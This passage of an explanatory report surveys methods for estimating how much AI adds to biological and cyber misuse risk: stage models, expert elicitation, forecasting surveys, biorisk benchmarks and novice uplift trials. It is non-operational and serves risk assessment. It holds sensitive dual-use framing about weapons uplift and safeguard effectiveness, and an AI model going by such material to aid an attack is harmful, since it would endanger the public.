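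Forecasting contests provide a better check because their questions eventually have known answers. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

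These results make it harder to dismiss simulated experts in general, and newer models might well do better than the one SaferAI used in 2025. The results would be most relevant to questions such as how many ransomware attacks there will be next quarter. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model can estimate the chance of passing one stage of an unprecedented biological attack, because there may never be an outcome to score the estimate against.

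Simulating a biology expert could also produce the hazardous material that an outside analyst is trying to avoid. SaferAI's prompts make the model reason through the task before it gives a number, and for some biological stages that reasoning would itself be hazardous. A company's filters might block it anyway.

### Stage models in biology

Righetti's report, published by the research organisation GovAI, ties risk to the results of hypothetical experiments instead of benchmark scores. It argues that if a result crossed a certain threshold, the risk would rise by roughly a certain amount unless the company added safeguards. One threshold is the ten-point rise in the share of science graduates capable of the laboratory work. Another is met if AI lets such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. A third covers AI that helps find more dangerous pathogens. Experts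 can debate the link between result and risk before anyone runs the experiment, and the people who run it need only announce whether the result crossed the threshold.

Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without this help, 14,000 if AI crosses the first two thresholds, and about 52,000 if it crosses all three. These figures may be too low on his own assumptions. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year. His figure is probably lower because it is the median of his simulated results. Expected deaths are an average, which is higher than the median when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

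Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% when AI crossed the first two thresholds, while Righetti's rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. The similarity may partly reflect anchoring on his numbers, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning. Even so, for some factors, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap with others'.

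Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's six steps to cyber and biology. Their cyber indicator is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no AI system completed before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in six. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of expected harm a year, most of it from ordinary crime such as phishing. They chose nearly all the inputs themselves.

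The $68 billion is therefore little more than an illustration, but the conclusion that the added harm is far above SB-53's $1 billion threshold is much more robust. That threshold applies to single incidents, though, rather than annual totals. The paper starts from $500 billion of cyber damage a year worldwide. If the true figure is $100 billion, the low end of the range, the added harm falls to about $14 billion. If defenders' own AI cancels three-quarters of the added harm from ordinary crime, it falls to about $31 billion.

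The paper's stage model also helps explain why it sets no number for biology. AI already does very well on tests of the stages that depend mainly on information, but the remaining stages depend more on physical work and tacit knowledge. As in the worked example, help with the easy stages matters little while a hard one still blocks most attempts. The paper therefore proposes stricter safeguards only when expert estimates show substantial uplift at the hard stages, and nobody has published such estimates. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and AI design tools to make the hard stages easier, so those stages may not remain a barrier.

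### When the stages are connected

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage can give a badly wrong estimate if the analyst forgets that each one should be conditional on passing the earlier stages. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers could pass the first stage, 20% the second and 5% the third. Multiplying these gives a success rate of 0.1%. But if skill carries over completely, everyone who can pass the third stage can also pass the other two, so the true rate is 5%, or 50 times higher.

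The remedy, which Anterola and colleagues recommend, is to ask about a particular kind of attacker who has already reached the stage in question. SaferAI also makes each stage conditional on success at the one before, but it treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, even though more people would presumably try if success became more likely. One of the modellers calls this a limiting assumption in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Statistical methods can link the factors, but they require more estimates from already busy experts, and the modeller doubts that the benefit would justify the extra work.

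That is a reasonable choice when the links are weak, but Righetti's results suggest that this one can be strong. In his model, raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If instead one graduate in a million tries each year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. A model that holds motivation fixed while AI makes attacks easier could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

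### Routes that nobody listed

Some stages can be passed in more than one way. With two independent routes, the chance of getting through is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If the third stage in the worked example had a second route that also worked 5% of the time, the chance of passing that stage would be 9.75%, and the total risk would almost double. Leaving out a route is the same as assuming it never works, which always makes the estimate too low. Forgetting an obstacle makes the estimate too high.

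Risk modellers sometimes add a "leak" term, a small probability that an attacker succeeds in some way the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the need for one but set it to zero for simplicity. Outside analysts have more reason than most to include one, because secrecy can hide entire routes from them. Someone with access could tell them how large to make the term, or how many routes are missing, without describing any route. Righetti's reviewers could make a cruder correction, since they saw the model's result and could then replace it with their own overall judgement.

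Missing scenarios are harder to correct for. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that have happened before, which Murray and colleagues defend by arguing that entirely new ones are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. They are more worried about extreme outcomes, because their experts estimate a range for the average damage, not for the worst case. The total is therefore probably too low if a few attacks do most of the harm. This may be the method's most serious weakness for estimating catastrophic misuse, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

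### Numbers that look like measurements

A figure such as 0.15% a year can easily be mistaken for a measurement. The nuclear industry debated the value of such estimates in the 1970s, when US regulators commissioned the first large study to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. One adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study was heavily criticised when it came out in 1975, and the regulator rejected some of its findings in 1979. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that it was still worth doing, because it let reviewers criticise specific data and assumptions instead of a general assurance of safety.

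The comparison has limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the classical methods assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. This is not true of general-purpose AI. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker can also look for the weakest barrier. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

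A vague statement is no more accurate than a rough number and is harder to disprove. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each attacker will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a common type once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens, and if it doesn't, the modellers will know that one of their assumptions needs to change.

No such test exists in biology, so the way estimates are presented matters more. Some modellers replace exact probabilities with broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or more. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic without AI's help is 0.02% to 1.4%, or about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 70. This range is harder to remember than the single figure of 0.15%, but it gives a much better idea of what he knows.

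## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Most of the probabilities in a biological risk model are somebody's judgement, so the result depends on how the modeller collects those judgements. If the modeller puts several experts in a room and asks them, the most senior or most confident person tends to speak first and influence the others' answers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them, and much of the structure exists to limit this influence.

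### Delphi and IDEA

Many of these procedures descend from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed early in the Cold War. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and each expert can then revise. This repeats for several rounds. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The experts may have learned from one another's reasons, or the outliers may just have conformed to the group. Readers can't tell from the narrower range which happened, or whether it contained the right answer.

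The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used for its cyber models, is a modified Delphi, as Murray and colleagues describe it. The letters stand for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider them before they settle on a number.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts compare evidence and interpretations.
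3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines these with a formula, so nobody has to agree.

Suppose one expert gives attackers a 10% chance of passing some stage and another gives them 0.1%. When they discuss their estimates, they find that the first had assumed a trained team and the second a lone amateur. Once both consider the same attacker, their estimates might be 2% and 0.5%. The remaining gap is a real disagreement worth keeping.

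Hazardous material interferes mostly with discussion among experts. An expert whose estimate depends on information they can't share can give the number but not the reason, and the others must decide how far to trust it. Organisers may also avoid the discussion. Williams explains that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament kept a question about biological risk out of the main event because of information hazards, and asked about catastrophic risks from pathogens in separate one-off surveys instead. People who answer a one-off survey never hear the others' arguments, so their misunderstandings stay in the results.

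### Weighting experts by their answers

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight, although some are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to measure how well each expert does this. The facilitator adds questions from the same field whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

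Suppose two experts answer ten such questions. The first expert's ranges contain the truth nine times and the second's only four times. Cooke's method calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This is roughly 0.7 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second, depending on exactly where the answers fall. The method multiplies this probability by a score for how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't score well by giving very wide ones. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets over 300 times as much weight. In practice the facilitator would often drop the second expert.

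Testing experts on questions with known answers works well for subjects such as how fast a pipe corrodes, where there are plenty of similar measurements. There are few suitable questions about catastrophic misuse because nobody has carried out an attack on that scale. A facilitator could ask about laboratory accidents, small attacks or the results of an unpublished experiment, but an expert who knows those subjects well may still be poor at estimating the chance of something unprecedented.

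Asking about many different rare events doesn't help much either in telling whose estimates are better. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.3% chance and another gives each a 1.5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 74% if the first expert is right and 22% if the second is. If none happened, that would therefore favour the first expert by only about three to one.

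Experts' pooled judgements have worked well for forecasting the toll of a disaster that had already begun. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a panel's combined forecast from mid-March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed fewer than 100 Americans. The forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 US deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model that the federal government was using later that month predicted 81,000. The actual number was about 350,000. The panel's forecast was clearly more useful, but its members could watch the epidemic growing, whereas forecasters of misuse have to estimate whether someone will start one.

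### The July 2025 study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises what was then the largest survey on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

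The respondents first gave a baseline estimate. They then gave new estimates for thirteen hypothetical cases, each assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown AI to have a particular capability. They also estimated how much safeguards would help.

| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
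| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The superforecasters' results resembled the experts'.

The safeguards had two parts. Governments would require the most advanced models to stay closed and to have protections against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous answers. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought that together these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. That estimate applies only if governments adopt both rules, and it doesn't cover capable models that anyone can download.

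The respondents did much worse at predicting AI progress. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the thirteen capabilities by then.

Anyone who answered both 0.3% and 1.5% must have put the chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026 at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The early result showed that this low baseline depended partly on a wrong belief about AI. Taken literally, these respondents' answers imply that they should have raised their estimate to 1.5% in April 2025. TIME took roughly this view, announcing in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

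That goes too far, because a test that AI passes at least five years early may have been easier, or less like real laboratory work, than the respondents thought when they gave the 1.5%. If so, passing it should raise the estimate by less.

A conditional forecast also does not estimate causal effect, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls a known flaw of the format. Respondents who imagined AI matching virologists by early 2026 probably also imagined faster progress elsewhere, including in other tools an attacker could use. So some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects that wider progress rather than the ability to troubleshoot experiments.

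There is a little evidence about how people reacted in practice. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people, mainly about a laboratory trial, in which the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The group of respondents was slightly different, and so was the threshold, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, a fivefold rise in experts' estimates should have been visible. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original respondents the same questions again, which would be a much better check.

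The 0.3% baseline probably covers more than misuse. Parry and colleagues specify that "human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, and the July 2025 study uses the same term. If it means the same there, the baseline overstates the risk of deliberate attacks. In that case, the difference between the baseline and the conditional estimates is a better guide to what AI adds, although AI could also make accidents more likely.

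The July 2025 study is weaker confirmation of Righetti's model, which went from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, than an independent study would be, because the two projects drew on the same small community. Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run the survey of his reviewers, and also thanks Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the July 2025 study.

Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack, so the pool of experts is small. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop discussed using skilled forecasters or language models as substitutes. SaferAI has already used language models to simulate experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes. Although AI systems now match top human forecasters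 on ordinary questions, Astral Codex Ten reports that an earlier test by the institute found them significantly worse on conditional ones. They may have improved since, but any remaining weakness would matter because the most informative questions in the July 2025 study were conditional.

### What a median hides

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. It is popular because one absurd reply can't move it much, but it also conceals how far apart the respondents are. Take two imaginary panels of five experts each:

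| | Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.29% |
| Panel B | 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1%, 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.12% |

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which is equivalent to averaging their orders of magnitude. The choice between them hardly matters in panel A, but in panel B the mean is nearly 20 times the geometric mean.

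The most worried expert in panel B contributes almost 90% of the mean. If that expert went from 10% to 20%, the mean would rise to 4.3% while the median stayed at 0.3%. The geometric mean is more sensitive than the mean to very low answers. If the least worried expert went from 0.001% to 0.00001%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.12% to 0.05%, and the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

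Which average to use depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the right model and the analyst has no idea which, the analyst's probability should be the mean, 2.3%. But if all five are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is more sensible. Disagreement about catastrophic misuse probably has both causes. A government worried about expected deaths shouldn't rely on the median alone, because an expert who says 10% might be right.

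In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, the median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200, so "experts say 0.3%" is a poor description of what experts think.

Comparing medians can also mislead. The 0.3% and 1.5% in the July 2025 study are the medians of two separate sets of answers, so they may come from different people, and the typical respondent did not necessarily expect a fivefold rise. The bars on the institute's chart show how precisely the survey estimates the median, not the range of opinion. With enough respondents, they would shrink almost to nothing even if the experts disagreed widely.

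### Twelve percent by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. In the second and third rounds, the specialists saw charts of the group's earlier answers and anonymous comments explaining them.

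Each person estimated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 84 claimed it for the category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. They divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by September 2030. On average, they gave the catastrophic level 21% if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and 12% with practical, cost-effective measures.

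The 12% is 40 times the 0.3% from the July 2025 study, but the two numbers describe very different things.

| | July 2025 study | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Epidemic caused by people | Harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons of any kind |
| Threshold | More than 100,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to rights, democracy and so on |
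| Period | One year | Five years |
| Average | Median | Mean |
| Respondents | Specialists in biology and biosecurity | Specialists in AI risk |

Arithmetic can remove only the difference in period. A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year, since 0.975 to the fifth power is roughly 0.88. Using the annual figure cuts the ratio from 40 to about 8.

The definition probably explains much of the rest. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world at least $100 billion a year. If AI were responsible for a fifth of that, and a respondent added up the losses over five years, the total would reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the damage already exceeded it. The higher death toll in the definition lowers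 the probability, since an event that kills a million people is rarer than one that kills 100,000. Respondents gave one probability for all kinds of harm together, so a figure for deaths alone can't be extracted.

News coverage left out this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", though a respondent could have been thinking only of financial losses.

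Survey results also depend on who responds. The researchers invited 826 specialists directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who are worried about AI are presumably more likely to accept an invitation or nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

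The format may also have pushed the numbers up. Someone who divides 100 points among five boxes tends to put something in each, and few people would give a box only 0.3 points. All 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, received more than 5% for catastrophe even with the practical measures. An even split would give every box 20%, which is close to the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. But the respondents rated some risks well above others, so the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

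The respondents also disagreed a great deal. Their average answer was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual answers. If all 84 people answered, its width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points, so many must have been close to zero and some well over 50%.

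The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. The specialists answered Saeri and colleagues' survey in late 2025, after AI had matched the virologists, so 1.5% a year is arguably a fairer comparison than 0.3%. Compared with 1.5%, 2.5% a year isn't surprisingly high for a category that adds cyberattacks, other weapons and financial loss. But neither survey supports the other, because respondents to the two surveys could have given these numbers whether they completely agreed or completely disagreed about epidemics.

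Experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's article on its dashboard gave a catastrophe related to AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. This 0.3% covers the whole period up to 2030, whereas the 0.3% median in the July 2025 study is for a single year, so anyone quoting the number should specify which estimate they mean.

### Judgements in words

Governments often ask a committee for a report instead of running a survey. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that existing AI tools for biology could help design fairly simple components but not an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data were lacking. The committee recommended watching for such data to appear, but did not estimate the probability of an attack.

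This explains why the committee wasn't more worried and what development should change its view, which a median expert estimate of 0.3% can't do on its own. But the committee looked mainly at specialised biological tools, so its conclusion doesn't settle how much a general chatbot can help a beginner.

The broader *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also says it is difficult to assess how much practical barriers still hold attackers back. This is a fair account of the evidence, but the first point repeats the companies' own "cannot rule out" statements without adding new evidence.

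Describing a probability in words can hide disagreement even better than a median does. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A committee that has to approve every sentence is under constant pressure to find phrases that its members can accept despite such differences.

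Some critics would still prefer words to numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI don't come from a validated method, and that people trust them too much because most numbers they see do. It also argues that officials who restrict people's freedom owe the public an explanation, and that citing forecasters' 10% estimate isn't one. The essay is about extinction and explicitly doesn't reject forecasting in general. Estimates of the risk of a large epidemic are somewhat better supported, since forecasters can reason from smaller attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks. But officials who act on those estimates owe the public an explanation too, which is hardest to give when the reasons are secret.

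Funding decisions still require a rough estimate of the risk's size. In the July 2025 study, experts estimated that safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus. That is at least 850 expected deaths avoided per year, or at least 85 if the experts overstated the effect tenfold. A finance ministry can compare either number with the cost of checking DNA orders, but it can't make that comparison if the risk is only described as "difficult to assess".

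## Tests that use harmless substitutes

The July 2025 survey asked experts how much the risk would rise if AI passed certain tests. Researchers can't ethically have volunteers make a weapon and count how many succeed, so they rely on proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that require similar skills. A volunteer might try to produce a virus that can't make anyone ill, or answer questions about why a routine experiment failed. Researchers can usually publish the results without spreading hazardous material, so these tests provide some of the most direct evidence that outside analysts can examine.

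Estimating risk from a proxy test takes two inferences. The first is that people who do better at the harmless task would also do better at the dangerous one. This can be wrong if the harmless task is easier, or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. The second is how much the extra ability adds to the risk, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and on the stages that the test leaves out.

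*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* lists five qualities of a good laboratory proxy. Safety comes first, and the task must stay safe even when a beginner makes mistakes. The task should also be hard enough that almost nobody can complete it without AI, since a study can't detect uplift if everyone succeeds without it. It should resemble what an attacker would do, divide into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and produce results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. These aims conflict, since making a task safer often makes it less realistic. According to the paper, finding a task that is both hard and realistic enough would probably take an immense investment.

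### Three benchmarks

The cheapest proxy tests are benchmarks, which need no volunteers once the questions are written. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests that eight AI companies used and found that three public benchmarks were the most common.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Epoch AI's criticism |
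|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | Knowledge related to hazards, through multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them on biology | Often resembles a science quiz |
| LAB-Bench | Usefulness as a research assistant, such as reading figures and finding errors in procedures | Not designed to measure risk; some of the errors are artificial |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments, often using tacit knowledge | The most informative of the three, but still questions on a screen |

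WMDP's questions may be quiz-like because it was meant to help developers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can find mistakes inserted into published procedures. An attacker could look up the correct version, so it is unclear how a high score on that part relates to risk. VCT's questions are much closer to the problems of a working laboratory, and SecureBio, which made the test, tried to choose ones whose answers nobody can find online.

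Models had nearly saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench by June 2025 and have kept improving since. On LAB-Bench's questions about scientific figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.0% with tools in April 2026, compared with 75.1% for Anthropic's previous best model, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). VCT is much harder. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, yet OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in early 2025 (METR, 2026). The experts' score is low partly because a correct answer requires picking out every true statement from a list, and someone guessing on a list of five would succeed once in 32 tries.

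More recent results are harder to interpret. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct leap. Progress may have slowed, or the tests may have little room left to show it. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would hide much of that improvement.

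Ho and Berg point out that a low score on these benchmarks is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably won't help a beginner much, so failure is good evidence of safety. But one that answers them all might be very helpful or only good at exams, so the benchmarks were most useful while models were failing them.

Newer tests are designed to resemble everyday laboratory work more closely. OpenAI still uses LAB-Bench-style questions, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version, so a model cannot guess from a list of answers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System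 Card* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card also describes a simulated laboratory in which a model planned changes to three benign stand-in organisms.

Models do noticeably worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company's own test unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment. Graders compared their choices with what the laboratory had done. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Some of the shortfall may reflect reasonable disagreement, since the laboratory's choice wasn't necessarily the best one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it, though a beginner would struggle to supply such hints.

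### Novices with a chatbot

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a beginner can get the same answers out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) tested this by comparing novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Participants had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

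AI access multiplied the novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On VCT, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet group and 22.2% for experts. They beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had an expert score.

The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The written tests relied on only ten novices, who alternated between working with and without AI. Some of the study's participants had tested language models before, so they were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

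On one long virology task, AI provided no measurable benefit, with the internet group scoring 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants didn't have to find it. This suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from faster searching, though the researchers had accidentally left out part of the virology task's instructions.

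The models often did better alone than with a human partner. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The study shows that the models contained a great deal of knowledge and that novices could extract some of it, but not that the novices had learned to do anything in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models' safeguards did little to hinder participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 89.6% would include people whose questions never triggered a refusal and people who met one but didn't mention it.

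### Attack plans on paper

Researchers can also ask volunteers to write a plan for an attack and have specialists grade it. In an early study of this kind, published in 2024, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. There was no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (*p* = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't transform attack planning.

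The account of RAND's study comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a much larger experiment at Amazon. That experiment had 527 usable entries across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields, 139 of them in biology. Some participants planned with an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing how each was written.

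Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biology, and Amazon then added safeguards that brought the model back below the threshold. The study's standard for "material" was strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones, so a smaller or less consistent benefit in biology would not have counted. Graders also rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level instruction, so good instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a better plan.

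In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its Beam model with a different baseline, the existing rival model Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from one of the two models, without knowing which (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This tests whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get from Kimi K3, but not whether either model is better than the internet. Reflection says the study was too small for statistical significance.

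Nobody carries out the plans in such studies, so the grades are expert judgements about what would happen. Gupta and colleagues accept that this is unavoidable. A plan can also look convincing on paper and still fail because the person who wrote it can't keep cells alive in a dish.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory to find out whether AI improves practical skill. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common, harmless task with bacteria. Three of the five who had an OpenAI model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In an earlier version of the pilot, which used a model with vision and voice, the model's instructions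 often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, from the research nonprofit Active Site. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone took a short course in using AI before being assigned to a group.

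The trial ran from June to August 2025 and gave participants 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to work out which procedures to follow and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group had produced them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Together, these tasks require many of the skills needed to make a virus from scratch. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed all three.

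| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding and 63% of the internet group. This is weaker evidence, because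 leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, and one of several comparisons is fairly likely to look significant by chance.

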